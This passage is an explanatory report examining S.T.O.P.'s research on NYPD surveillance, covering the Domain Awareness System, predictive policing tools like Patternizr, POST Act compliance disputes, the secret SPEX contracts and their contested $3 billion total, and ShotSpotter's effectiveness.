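# S.T.O.P.'s reports on NYPD surveillance spending and predictive policing tools

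## Predictive policing at the NYPD and the 2020 disclosure law

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) is a New York non-profit that researches police surveillance and campaigns and litigates against it. It focuses mainly on the New York City Police Department (NYPD), the largest municipal police force in the United States, with about 36,000 officers. S.T.O.P.'s reports cover the department's surveillance spending, crime-forecasting software, gunshot-detecting microphones, database of alleged gang members, and monitoring of social media.

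Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer, launched S.T.O.P. in 2019. Michelle Dahl is now its executive director, and Eleni Manis directs its research. Its funders have included the Calyx Institute, a privacy non-profit that supported one of the reports discussed below. S.T.O.P.'s *Research Standards & Practices* opens by stating that its researchers "are advocates". The group promises to post its datasets and to refuse gifts from any firm that profits from selling surveillance technology. Its peer reviewers are partner advocacy groups, lawyers and other researchers who may well share its aims, which is a good reason to read its claims alongside audits and court records.

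### The Domain Awareness System

The NYPD's forecasting tools are part of a larger network, the Domain Awareness System (DAS), which the department built with Microsoft. Development began in 2008. The system joins cameras, licence plate readers, sensors and police records so that an officer can search them together. S.T.O.P.'s *Dragnet City*, which draws on the NYPD's public statements, also lists drone and helicopter video, alerts from the ShotSpotter gunshot microphones, and records of calls to 911 and to 311, the city's line for non-emergency complaints. The *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) in a federal lawsuit against the system alleges that the DAS also takes in DNA profiles, iris scans, phone taps and traces of cryptocurrency payments. The NYPD evidently has iris recognition and cryptocurrency tools, since it publishes policies for them, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove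 that the results all flow into the DAS.

Their main objection is to combining data from different sources. A single plate reader records that a car passed a corner at a certain time. An officer who can search five years of those readings together with thirty days of camera footage and a person's arrest history can work out where that person went before anyone suspected them of anything.

The NYPD extended the DAS to every precinct in 2013 and to officers' phones between June 2015 and April 2016. S.T.O.P. describes every officer's current access as "unfettered", but the NYPD's 2021 policy for the DAS, which the complaint quotes in a footnote, limited viewing of live camera feeds to detectives, sergeants and higher ranks. It is less clear how well the department enforces such limits. In 2015 the Comptroller, the city's elected chief auditor, found that the department had no adequate criteria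 for reviewing what users did in the system, and that some former employees still had working access. NYPD's *Domain Awareness System (DAS)* (2026), the policy as updated on 4 February 2026, provides for removing access when a person's job no longer requires it.

### Forecasting where crime will happen

Predictive policing applies statistical models to past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who may be involved. The NYPD began by forecasting places. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, assembled the *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* from department records. The timeline dates the first in-house algorithms to 2013, when the DAS reached the precincts. The department used them to help decide where to put its resources. Until then it had relied on "hot-spot" maps of past crime, which staff sometimes still drew by hand.

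In 2015 the NYPD also began talking to companies. Three joined a trial at no cost to the city: PredPol, whose founders had developed their algorithm with the Los Angeles police; Azavea, which made a product named HunchLab; and Keystats, a data analytics firm from Bronxville, New York. PredPol's founders described a model with only three inputs, the type, place and time of past crimes. Azavea asked for those and for the locations of schools, hospitals, subway entrances, methadone clinics, pawn shops, liquor licences and laundries. The NYPD told PredPol that it would rather see vendors use data other than the department's crime records, such as the census.

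For each precinct, platoon (in effect, shift) and category of crime, a vendor had to pick five boxes, 300 feet on a side, where it expected crimes to occur. The categories were robbery, assault, burglary, several kinds of larceny, and shootings. NYPD analysts discussed scoring the forecasts by true positives (a crime in a predicted box), false negatives (a crime outside the predicted boxes) and false positives (a predicted box with no crime).

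PredPol wanted to draw its own boxes instead of using the fixed grid, which it said forced it to make forecasts for places where the chance of a crime was practically zero. The NYPD refused, saying it had to evaluate all vendors equally, and complained about missing predictions and error messages. PredPol withdrew on 17 May 2016, saying only that the work was no longer a "strategic fit". The trial ended on 6 June after about 40 days, short of the department's planned minimum of 45.

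In a summary of the documents, the Brennan Center writes that the NYPD decided after the trial to develop an in-house algorithm. But the Center's timeline, which relies on a 2017 paper by the DAS's developers, shows in-house algorithms in use three years before the trial. The NYPD most likely already had its own forecasts and continued developing them after the trial ended.

Much of this is public only because the Brennan Center went to court. In June 2016 it requested the records under New York State's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), which requires agencies to justify any refusal. The NYPD rejected the whole request within about two weeks, saying disclosure would "reveal non-routine techniques and procedures". It also rejected the Brennan Center's appeal, adding trade secrets and computer security to its reasons. The Brennan Center sued that December. Judge Barbara Jaffe ordered disclosure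 a year later, and in March 2019 the department handed over 1,397 pages in no clear order.

Most of the forecasts were missing. An NYPD official swore in an affidavit that the tool does not "store, maintain, or recreate" its past predictions. This prevents the most direct check, which is to compare the predicted locations with where crimes later occurred and with who lives there.

### Patternizr

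Patternizr, which the NYPD began using in December 2016, scores how similar two crimes are so that an analyst can judge whether the same person or group may have committed both. It does not forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Its developers at the department, Alex Chohlas-Wood and Evan Levine, described it in a 2019 paper. Griffard (2019), a fellow in the criminal defence practice of the Legal Aid Society, examined their account in *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*

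The tool covers robbery, burglary and grand larceny, with a separate model for each. The developers chose 39 attributes for comparing crimes, including distance, date and time, the type of premises, any weapon, the number of suspects, suspects' height and weight, the property taken, and the wording of the complaint. They then trained the models on about 10,000 patterns from 2006 to 2015. Some were official patterns that analysts had found by hand. The developers derived others from arrests, treating several crimes of the same type as a pattern if police had arrested one person for them within two days.

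Each model uses decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a pair of crimes. Training determines how much each attribute counts. For example, a short distance between two thefts is better evidence of a link for pickpocketing than for shoplifting, because pickpockets tend to work around one corner while shoplifters range across the city.

An analyst opens a crime report and presses a button, and the software returns ten possibly related crimes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The analyst reads them and decides whether any belong together. If so, investigators treat the group as one pattern and apply a lead from one case, such as a known suspect, to the rest.

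The NYPD's most cited success began with a shoplifter who took power drills from a hardware shop and threatened an employee with a hypodermic needle. An analyst using Patternizr found a near-identical robbery in a distant precinct, linked two more larcenies to the pair, and passed the file to a detective, whose suspect later pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault. Analysts searching by hand had mostly kept to their own precincts, so they would have tended to miss such a link. When Griffard wrote, the department had made only one other example public, a series of thefts from gym lockers in Midtown, and two successful cases don't show how often the tool points to the wrong person.

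### The feedback loop

Critics of predictive policing point out that police records reflect where officers look as well as where crime happens. If forecasts from a model trained on those records guide future patrols, they can perpetuate past imbalances in where officers look.

Two hypothetical areas, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols and, for historical reasons, put six in North and four in South. Each patrol records five offences a month, so North shows 30 recorded offences and South 20, although crime in the two is equal. Later figures depend on how the police use these numbers and on whether anyone besides the patrols adds to them. The table gives recorded offences in both areas under three assumptions.

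| Month | Patrols follow the records in proportion | One patrol a month moves to the area with more records | Patrols follow the records in proportion, and residents also report 50 offences in each area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 20 | 30 / 20 | 80 / 70 |
| 2 | 30 / 20 | 35 / 15 | 77 / 73 |
| 3 | 30 / 20 | 40 / 10 | 76 / 74 |

Under proportional allocation the bias stays constant, so the records keep justifying six patrols in North. If patrols instead keep moving towards the area with the higher count, North appears to have four times the crime of South after three months. Software that ranks places and picks the top few, as the vendors had to do in the NYPD's trial, behaves more like this second method. Residents' reports do not depend on patrols, so they reduce the bias. Under proportional allocation, they shrink the excess by two thirds each month.

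The risk of bias in predictive policing tools therefore depends heavily on the type of crime they analyse. Griffard cites a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac used public health data to estimate drug use across Oakland, California. They found it fairly even, but police records of drug crime clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas. When they ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on those records, it flagged areas that the police data already over-represented. Officers find most drug offences by looking for them, whereas they usually learn of burglaries and robberies from victims. The NYPD's trial dealt with crimes of the second kind, as does Patternizr, so the Oakland result is a weaker guide to New York than critics sometimes suppose. Bias is still a concern because people who call the police have biases of their own, as Griffard points out, and arrests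 helped to define the patterns from which Patternizr learned.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine had this criticism in mind when they designed the tool. They left out suspects' race and gender, and they kept location "extremely coarse" because a precise address can stand in for race. They also compared the races of suspects in the pairs of crimes that Patternizr recommended with those in existing patterns and in randomly drawn pairs. They found "no evidence" that it recommended suspects of any race at a higher rate than random pairing would.

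That result is real, but it addresses a narrower question than the one critics ask. The random pairs come from the same police records as the recommended ones, so if a group is overrepresented in those records, it will be overrepresented in both sets and the test will show no disparity. The comparison also doesn't cover what happens after a recommendation. The developers regard expert review as the most important safeguard, while Griffard fears that a reviewer who has just seen a high score will trust the computer (automation bias) or look for reasons to agree with it (confirmation bias). Settling that disagreement would require figures on how many bad matches reviewers reject and on who is arrested, and the fairness test provided neither. The New York Civil Liberties Union asked the department to let independent researchers audit such systems before using them on the public.

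### The POST Act and the dispute over compliance

Much of S.T.O.P.'s criticism of these tools, which appears in several documents, concerns disclosure. The group has relied mainly on the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a city law that S.T.O.P. (2021) says it was founded partly to get enacted. Council members introduced the bill in 2017 against strong police opposition, and one NYPD official predicted that the disclosures would appear in an al-Qaeda magazine. The council passed it in June 2020, after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, and Mayor Bill de Blasio signed it the next month.

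The act requires the NYPD to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. The policy must describe what the tool can do, the rules for its use, how the department secures the data, how long it keeps them, and who inside and outside the force can see them. It must also cover training, internal oversight, any tests for effects on health, and any disparate impact on protected groups. The act does not give anyone a veto over the technologies. S.T.O.P. ranks it among the weakest of more than a dozen such local laws, many of which require approval before police acquire a tool or allow private citizens to sue.

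The NYPD published its draft policies on 11 January 2021, took public comments for 45 days, and issued final policies on 11 April. In its comment on the DAS draft, S.T.O.P. objected that the department identified those with access to its systems only as "agencies at the local, state, and federal level" and addressed bias with a sentence saying that it prohibits profiling. S.T.O.P. compared listing such common security measures as two-factor login and standard encryption to advertising a car by its seatbelts. The letter concluded that "the NYPD is breaking the law."

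In *Above the Law?*, Manis and Cahn (2021) made the same case in October against the full set of final policies. The department had copied its passages on outside access and disparate impact word for word from the drafts. Its main addition to the rules of use was that officers may use a tool only "for legitimate law enforcement purposes". In some drafts, it had denied using artificial intelligence with tools even though its other statements indicated that it did. It deleted those denials from the final versions without replacing them. By contrast, Seattle police name vendors and models, and Berkeley police require body-camera video to be kept for at least 60 days.

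Some of Manis and Cahn's claims are too broad. They write that only two final policies, for body cameras and ShotSpotter, identify a vendor, but S.T.O.P.'s own comment on the DAS draft had noted a "fleeting reference" to Microsoft. Their footnotes also list several definite retention periods, including 30 days for closed-circuit video and five years for plate readings. Their central observation, that the department reused stock language where the law requires details about particular tools, is well supported because the city's own inspectors made it too.

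Those inspectors work in the Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD), the city body that investigates the department's policies and must audit its POST Act disclosures every year. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that their first audit, in November 2022, concluded that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the act, but also listed gaps like those S.T.O.P. criticises. The rules-of-use section had the same language in 83 per cent of the policies. Only five of the 36 policies addressed disparate impact, because the department took the law to mean the impact of the written policy and not of the technology. The department could also start using a new device without telling anyone, because it grouped similar tools under one heading. For example, it included Digidog, a robot with cameras and microphones,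 under "Situational Awareness Cameras".

S.T.O.P. and OIG-NYPD disagree less about the facts than about what the statute requires. The clearest example is the passage on outside agencies, which S.T.O.P. calls a violation and OIG-NYPD found lawful but too general to inform the public. If OIG-NYPD is right, the remedy lies more with the Council, which wrote the law, than with a judge.

Later audits came closer to S.T.O.P.'s view. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025) covers both audits from 2024. In May the inspectors accepted the NYPD's decision to handle several new technologies through addenda to old policies, but found that it had applied this approach too broadly in the case of Digidog. The department accepted five of their seven recommendations. In December they found that the main drone policy did not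 sufficiently disclose all the information the act requires, in effect a finding of non-compliance. The NYPD accepted all ten of their recommendations. However, of the 238 OIG-NYPD recommendations on all subjects that were due for assessment, the department had fully carried out 120. In 2025 the Council amended the POST Act through Local Law 56.

### *Dragnet City*, the lawsuit and DAS 2.0

On 27 October 2025, S.T.O.P. and the civil rights firm Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel sued the city in federal court over the surveillance itself, and S.T.O.P. released *Dragnet City* to coincide with the case. The first plaintiffs, Pamela Wridt and Robert Sauve, live in Bedford-Stuyvesant, Brooklyn, where two police cameras point at their living room and bedroom windows. According to S.T.O.P. (2025), the plaintiffs have covered the glass with foil.

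The plaintiffs argue that the Domain Awareness System (DAS) violates the First Amendment by discouraging speech and association, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches. They want the court to stop the city from using the system against people it does not suspect of a crime, and to require a warrant before officers search for a person's records. They also want it to order an access log and the deletion of all records after 90 days.

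The *Complaint and Jury Demand* discusses prediction in two places. The plaintiffs cite Patternizr as an example of software that draws links no officer could find by hand. They also describe a 2015 contract with Vigilant Solutions, a company with a national database of plate readings, whose platform can use a driver's past trips to forecast where they will be. That is closer to predicting individual behaviour than anything in the 2016 trial. The plaintiffs also contrast the NYPD's statement that the DAS "does not use video analytics" with the developers' description of machine learning inside it. This point is weaker, because a system can apply machine learning to crime reports without analysing any video.

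The department announced an expansion of the DAS while the case was in its early stages. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the system, presented "DAS 2.0" in her annual address on 10 February 2026. The new version sends information to officers in the field as events happen. Norwood News (2026) reported the example of an officer on the FDR Drive, a Manhattan highway, who learns that a stolen car has just passed a plate reader up ahead. A supervisor at a scene can watch live drone video and see the drone's location. S.T.O.P. (2026) condemned the plan two days later. Dahl called it "a software update we will not accept" and warned that it would help federal agencies at a time when the city had promised to protect immigrants.

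The lawsuit has since grown into a proposed class action with five named plaintiffs, and the city has asked Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. to dismiss it. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Wridt v. City of New York* (2026), the city argues that a camera does nothing an officer taking photographs in the street could not do, that people who go out in public accept the risk of observation, and that nobody suffers an injury until an officer looks them up. The center, a public interest law firm that supports the plaintiffs, replied in a July 2026 brief that the injury occurs when the government collects the information, whether or not anyone reviews it (Constitutional Accountability Center, 2026). It relied heavily on *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, to argue that people can keep a privacy interest in their movements even in public.

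If the judge agrees with the city that the plaintiffs have suffered no injury, they lack standing to sue, and he will not decide whether the DAS is constitutional. The motion was still pending in November 2026.

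## The secret Special Expenses contracts and what they cost

The POST Act required the NYPD to describe its surveillance tools, but not to publish what it paid for them. From 2007 to 2020, the NYPD bought many of those tools through the Special Expenses programme (SPEX), which kept the contracts out of public view. S.T.O.P. and the Legal Aid Society, a non-profit that represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, have been trying since 2020 to learn what the department bought and how much it paid.

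### How the programme worked

SPEX began with a memorandum of understanding in March 2007. The Legal Aid Society's history of the programme lists five signatories: the NYPD, the Comptroller, the Mayor's Office of Contract Services (which oversees city purchasing), the Department of Investigation and the Office of Management and Budget. Elsewhere, the Society also names the city's Law Department as a party. On 18 June 2010, the NYPD, the contracts office and the Comptroller signed an amendment to the protocol that required the NYPD to keep specified documents for each contract.

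City agencies normally publish a notice of what they want to buy and invite bids or explain why only one company can supply it. The resulting contract appears in public databases. SPEX purchases were kept out of public view, but apparently still went through some internal checks. In her *FOIL Request for NYPD Classified, Confidential Special Expense (SPEX) Purchase Contracts*, Akerman (2020), a Legal Aid lawyer, asked the contracts office for the NYPD's confidentiality notices, recommendations for awards, vendors' background questionnaires, findings on whether a vendor was fit to do business with the city, and correspondence with the budget office. She also asked for records that officials had completed or tracked "off-line".

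Legal Aid took the categories in its matching request to the NYPD from the 2007 and 2010 agreements, so these steps were probably part of the programme's own rules. The Department of Investigation also gave Legal Aid 150 pages of letters stating whether it had investigated particular vendors. Engadget's *NYPD secretly spent $159 million on surveillance tech* reports that the NYPD needed no approval from the City Council "or other city officials", which is probably right about the Council but too strong about other officials.

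The NYPD redacted documents before giving them to the Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, and the programme did not allow the Comptroller to keep unredacted copies. Even the seller's name was sometimes missing from the Comptroller's files. Akerman also asked for a list of people authorised to review the confidential contracts, which suggests that a few named staff could read the originals. The NYPD kept its own set only on paper, in one restricted place.

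On 30 July 2020, two weeks after the mayor signed the POST Act, Comptroller Scott Stringer told the NYPD that he intended to end the programme. He reasoned that the act would make much of the secrecy pointless. The termination took effect on 27 August.

### The case for secrecy

The NYPD used SPEX because it had decided that surveillance technology would work better if the public did not know about it, and that open purchasing would reveal it, according to *Matter of Legal Aid Socy. v Records Access Officer* (2025), a decision of the Appellate Division, First Department, a state appeals court. The department tied this reasoning mainly to terrorism. The argument has some force for a new device, since people who know that police can locate a phone may leave theirs at home.

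The argument for secrecy is weaker for prices and for a system like the DAS, which NYPD staff described in a 2017 paper. After the department published its POST Act policies in April 2021, disclosing the contracts could no longer reveal the existence of the tools those policies covered.

The NYPD and Legal Aid still disagree about how secret SPEX was. At a City Council hearing in February 2025, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Inquiry into NYPD's special expense purchase contracts (SPEC agreements)* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber said that the process "was not a secret" because the Comptroller and others took part, and that the rules of the time permitted non-public contracts. Jerome Greco, who heads Legal Aid's digital forensics unit, called the idea that everybody knew "absolutely false", according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's lack of transparency on surveillance contracts*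 (2025). He pointed out that the NYPD had digitised its records of homicides, rapes and confidential informants, and he doubted that purchase contracts were more sensitive. Gerber is right that other city officials agreed to the arrangement, but their agreement did not inform the Council, which votes on the police budget.

### Three totals in fifteen months

S.T.O.P. and Legal Aid separately asked the Comptroller for the contracts, then jointly threatened to sue. The Comptroller's office released its redacted copies in batches between May 2021 and April 2022, and the two groups announced a running total.

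On 10 August 2021, S.T.O.P. (2021) put the cost of the Special Expenses contracts at more than $159 million. Five weeks later, after obtaining another batch of records, S.T.O.P. (2021) raised the figure to more than $277 million. On 14 November 2022, S.T.O.P. (2022) put it at nearly $3 billion, including more than $400 million for the Domain Awareness System (DAS).

S.T.O.P.'s total went up because the Comptroller released more documents about past purchases. It would have gone up in the same way if the NYPD's spending had been flat or falling, so the later totals are not evidence that the department's surveillance has grown since the attacks of 11 September 2001, although S.T.O.P. presented them that way. A year-by-year breakdown could show growth, but S.T.O.P. did not give one in its announcements.

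In August 2021, ID Tech Wire reported sums for several of the individual contracts. Engadget named KeyW and Palantir, a data analysis company, but gave no price for either. The figures for Harris Corporation, a defence contractor, come from later NYPD records, which Powelson described in a Queens newspaper article, *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public*. Several of these vendors sold cell-site simulators, often called Stingrays after a Harris product. These imitate a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their location.

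| Vendor | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoTrak (later part of Idemia) | Unknown | $11.4 million | Biometric technology |
| Idemia | 2018 | $6.8 million | Biometrics, including facial recognition |
| Harris | 2013 | Over $1.2 million | Phone tracking, upgrades and maintenance |
| Elbit Systems | 2014, for five years | $800,000 | Maintenance of unspecified surveillance devices |
| American Science and Engineering | 2016 | $750,000 | Vans with X-ray equipment |
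| Harris | 2009, enlarged in 2011 | $697,180 | Phone tracking and maintenance |
| KeyW | Unknown | Unknown | Cell-site simulators |
| Palantir | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How far to trust the $3 billion

The priced contracts in the table total about $22 million, less than 1 per cent of $3 billion. Adding the $400 million for the DAS brings the share to about 14 per cent. S.T.O.P.'s announcement links to a database of the contracts, but it doesn't itemise the remaining $2.6 billion or explain how S.T.O.P. did the count.

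A contract's value can differ from the amount paid under it. S.T.O.P. wrote that the NYPD had made "nearly $3 billion" in purchases and that "we spend billions in secret". Government Technology, carrying a New York Daily News story, was more careful and described an estimated $3 billion in contracts that the department "entered into". A public contract usually has a maximum value, and an agency may order less. A contract may also outlast the programme. One SPEX-era contract for cameras ran from 2019 to 2024, so the NYPD would have paid much of it after the programme closed. Without payment records, it is safest to read the $3 billion as the face value of the agreements.

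Amendments and renewals could inflate the figure further. The NYPD ordered $610,791 of phone-tracking equipment and maintenance from Harris in 2009, then added to the order in 2011, bringing the total to $697,180. Someone working from paper records could easily count both sums and get $1,307,971, nearly twice the real value. There is no sign that S.T.O.P. made this mistake, but it has not described any step to prevent it.

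Greco told the Council that redactions in some of the Comptroller's copies hid both the vendor and the amount. Input's *The NYPD is quietly investing in enormous arsenal of surveillance tech* reported in 2021 that the two groups could not work out much about what the department had bought. If the vendor and the product are both redacted, the only evidence that a contract was for surveillance is that it went through SPEX. That is decent evidence, given the programme's purpose, but it isn't conclusive, because the appeals court described the purchases as "technology and surveillance products and services", which could include ordinary computer equipment.

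Redactions can also make the total too low, because redacted amounts can't be counted. The Comptroller also didn't have every document for every contract. The true value could therefore be higher or lower than S.T.O.P.'s figure, though I think double counting and unused contract ceilings could cause the largest errors.

The NYPD has never said how many SPEX contracts there are, but Legal Aid refers to "thousands." If there were 3,000, a total of $3 billion would mean an average of $1 million each. That is well within the range of the contracts whose prices are known, so this rough check does not rule out the total.

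SPEX ran for about 13 years and 5 months, so $3 billion averages roughly $220 million a year. The department's operating budget was about $6 billion in 2020 and smaller in earlier years, so the average was about 4 per cent of the budget or somewhat more. Most of a police budget goes on pay, so $220 million a year would be a very large share of what the NYPD had left for equipment and services. Either the programme covered much of the department's buying or the total includes money the department never spent.

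The NYPD has not offered a competing figure. In 2021 it said all the contracts predated the POST Act and so could not violate it, ID Tech Wire reported. This is correct for the purchases themselves. The act covers tools the department already owned but does not require it to disclose prices, so some press reports were wrong to treat the hidden spending itself as a violation. After the $3 billion announcement, a spokesperson called the groups' concerns "baseless" and cited the OIG-NYPD finding that the department had published the required policies, according to WCBS 880's *NYPD spent $3 billion on surveillance contracts but lacks transparency*. That response addressed the POST Act complaint but did not dispute the total.

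### Legal Aid's case for the originals

The NYPD's files could answer most of these questions. Legal Aid requested them under FOIL on 29 October 2020. The department refused in March 2021, saying the request did not describe the records well enough for a search. In April it rejected an appeal and added that the work would be too burdensome. Legal Aid sued that July.

At a hearing in July 2023, the NYPD called one witness, Kevin Murtagh, the lawyer who had overseen SPEX. He testified that the records filled about 60 banker's boxes and that only he and one colleague had the expertise to redact them. He said the job would take years even with three or four more lawyers. The department also argued that the case was moot because Legal Aid already had the Comptroller's copies. Legal Aid replied that those copies were incomplete and that the oldest redactions, made more than fifteen years earlier,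 might no longer be necessary.

In October 2023, Judge Lyle Frank of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, rejected both of the NYPD's arguments in *The Legal Aid Society vs. Records Access Officer*. The Comptroller did not have all the unredacted originals, he wrote, so the case was not moot. He accepted that the records contained sensitive material and would be slow to review, so he ordered the NYPD to produce them in quarterly instalments, starting by 31 March 2024. The department appealed and did not produce any of the records.

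Five appeals judges unanimously upheld the order on 6 February 2025. They objected mainly that Murtagh's evidence was too vague. He had not given the number of contracts, or estimated how many of the roughly 165,000 pages contained anything exempt from disclosure. He had not explained why the NYPD couldn't train more reviewers or use an outside firm under a confidentiality agreement. He had also barely mentioned the POST Act, which the court called a "seismic shift" because the department had by then publicly described the technologies itself. The NYPD had kept all the SPEX paperwork in one place because it was secret, which weakened the argument that searching it would be difficult.

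The victory has produced very little so far. Legal Aid went back to court in May 2025 because it had received neither records nor a reasonable timetable, and the NYPD agreed to produce documents every three months from 1 August. On 5 August it handed over 470 pages on the companies Harris, MorphoTrak, ComnetiX and DataWorks Plus. On 25 November it added 101 pages on the 2019–2024 camera contract with SecureWatch24, which said in a letter that it would claim trade secrecy over prices, quantities, part numbers and manufacturers' names. If the claim succeeds, the documents will be of little use for checking the total.

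The two productions total 571 pages, or 0.35 per cent of the files. At that rate the NYPD would need more than 140 years to finish. The appeals court cited a case in which the New York State Police estimated that one full-time reviewer would need over 22 years to review 440,000 pages. One person working at that speed could review the SPEX files in a little over eight years.

The department says it is complying and that only specialised staff can keep sensitive information out of the releases. Legal Aid considers some of the redactions in the first batch unjustified and has asked the NYPD to reconsider them. In July 2026 its page for the records still listed no production after November 2025, although the agreed schedule called for at least two more by then.

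### How purchases come to light now

With SPEX gone, outsiders can find many NYPD purchases in the city's public notices and databases if they know where to look. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez used two of the databases, Checkbook and PASSPort, to find a purchase of about $200,000 that another city agency had made for the department. Someone searching only for contracts in the NYPD's name could have missed it. Gerber could not confirm the purchase when she asked about it at the February 2025 hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Procurement of surveillance tools for NYPD by other agencies* (2025).

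The NYPD's planned 2026 purchase of FalcoNet drew far more attention. FalcoNet is a cell-site simulator from the Israeli company Cognyte that officers can carry in a backpack or mount on a vehicle or drone. The department announced in December 2025 that it intended to negotiate with Cognyte, and a city notice of 7 October 2026 put the three-year contract at up to $750,500. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Following protest*, the department proposed to buy without competition because it said only Cognyte could supply what it needed.

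The Daily News reported the plan on 24 October, and S.T.O.P. condemned it two days later. The group warned that such devices can identify everyone nearby and intercept their calls and texts, and it repeated its call for a statewide ban. It also called the tracker "AI-driven", although The Jerusalem Post found no published technical details showing what AI the NYPD's version would contain. The department said it would not listen to calls or collect texts from phones unrelated to an investigation. Its policy generally requires a warrant, with exceptions for some emergencies and missing people.

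On 27 October the NYPD dropped the no-bid plan, reportedly after Mayor Zohran Mamdani met Commissioner Tisch. A spokesman conceded that the deal "did not meet the criteria for a sole source procurement". The department had already undercut its sole-source claim by saying that it had "explored different cell-site simulators" before choosing this one, as The American Israelite's *NYPD drops no-bid contract for Israeli company after criticism from Mamdani allies* (2026) reports.

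The NYPD bought phone trackers from Harris in 2009, but the public did not see the order for sixteen years. This time, critics could object before the department signed anything. The NYPD still intends to buy a tracker, but because of their objections it will now invite competing bids. Cognyte can submit one.

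## ShotSpotter gunshot detection

The NYPD's ShotSpotter contract appears in the city's public spending database, unlike the SPEX contracts, so the dispute over it has been more about whether the system works than about secrecy. ShotSpotter uses microphones, software and human reviewers to detect and locate gunfire. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, Inc., sells it as a subscription priced per square mile. The NYPD signed its first agreement in 2014 and began receiving alerts in March 2015. By 2024 the department had more than 2,000 sensors covering about 90 square miles, a little under a third of the city.

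In S.T.O.P.'s July 2022 report, *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Webley-Brown, Sipek and colleagues (2022) argued that ShotSpotter wastes public money and officers' time and sends police into Black and Latino neighbourhoods without making those neighbourhoods safer.

### From a loud noise to a patrol car

According to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the NYPD's impact and use policy as updated on 4 February 2026, the department requests coverage for areas with repeated or rising shootings. The company's engineers then choose the exact sensor locations, which they do not disclose to the police. The sensors sit on buildings, utility poles and streetlights, and they record continuously, overwriting their oldest audio.

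When at least three sensors register a sharp bang, ShotSpotter's software works out where it came from. Sound travels about 1,100 feet a second, so a sensor 550 feet farther from a gunshot than its neighbour registers it half a second later. That delay places the source somewhere along a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the shot came from near where the two curves cross. The software also uses the angle at which the sound arrives. Wind, foliage and echoes off buildings cause errors, and the company recommends data from six sensors for the best results.

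Other software converts the sound into a picture and compares it with pictures of earlier sounds labelled as gunfire. S.T.O.P. doubts that a program designed to recognise images can do this reliably. This objection is weak because engineers often classify sounds this way. S.T.O.P.'s footnotes contain a better one. Company employees have written that they usually have no shell casings or video to prove what made a sound, so some of the software's training examples are probably mislabelled.

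A reviewer at the company then listens to a short clip and decides whether to alert the police, normally within a minute. The alert appears in the DAS at NYPD Operations. Staff there notify the communications section, and a dispatcher assigns a patrol.

Reviewers can also change a record later. In a Chicago murder case that S.T.O.P. describes, the software labelled a sound a firework, a reviewer changed it to a gunshot, and months later the company moved it to a different address. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence, and the defendant, Michael Williams, went free after nearly a year in jail. The company disputes that prosecutors withdrew the evidence because of the changes.

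The main change in the NYPD's account of ShotSpotter since 2022 is that sensors now keep 24 hours of audio instead of 30. The policy still does not mention the classification software. The department deleted a denial of using artificial intelligence from this policy, as it did from others, and its reason in this case was that the term has no standard definition. ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, advertises "AI- and data-driven solutions".

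### S.T.O.P.'s evidence in 2022

Webley-Brown and colleagues did their own analysis of New York data on cost and sensor placement. Using the spending database, they found that a 2021 renewal added three years and $22 million to the contract, which they said nearly doubled the NYPD's annual spending on it. The Comptroller's later figures suggest a smaller increase, from about $6.5 million a year before the renewal ($32.6 million over five years) to $7.3 million a year afterwards.

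To study where the NYPD placed ShotSpotter, S.T.O.P. used a photograph of an unpublished 2018 coverage map and matched it with census data. Of the 31 precincts with ShotSpotter, 15 were majority Black and seven majority Latino, together 71 per cent. S.T.O.P. did not consider the number of shootings in each precinct, so the analysis can't explain why the NYPD chose them. For Chicago, Cleveland, Atlanta and Kansas City, it relied on the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law organisation, and on reporting by Vice.

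S.T.O.P. relies on research elsewhere for its claims about results. It cites a 2021 study of 68 large counties in which Mitchell Doucette and colleagues found that gunshot detection had no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences. It also cites a study from Camden, New Jersey, where gunshot victims reached care sooner but did no better, and one from Hartford, Connecticut, where they did not reach care sooner. In the studies it cites from Brockton, Massachusetts, and Philadelphia, gunshot detection added to police work without solving more gun cases or confirming significantly more shootings.

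S.T.O.P. writes that a ShotSpotter engineer testified under oath that sensors can record normal conversation from 50 feet away. It takes this second-hand from City Council testimony by Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society, whom it also lists as an outside reviewer of the report. Two court cases give firmer evidence that the sensors can record speech. A California court admitted a sensor's voice recording as evidence in a murder trial, and in 2012 a Massachusetts court ruled that another recording broke the state's wiretap law.

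The NYPD writes that the sensors "cannot be used to covertly listen to conversations". It cites a 2019 review that New York University's Policing Project did at ShotSpotter's request. The reviewers called the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low" but noted that sensors could capture the voices of people nearby. The evidence supports the NYPD's claim of low risk, but not its claim that eavesdropping is impossible.

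### Rechecking the Chicago figures

S.T.O.P.'s most striking numbers come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covers 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. In its summary, S.T.O.P. writes that they produced less than one arrest per 200 "stops" and less than one recovered gun per 300. These ratios are correct if "stops" is changed to "alerts". The 244 arrests and 152 recovered guns work out to one arrest per 206 alerts and one gun per 330.

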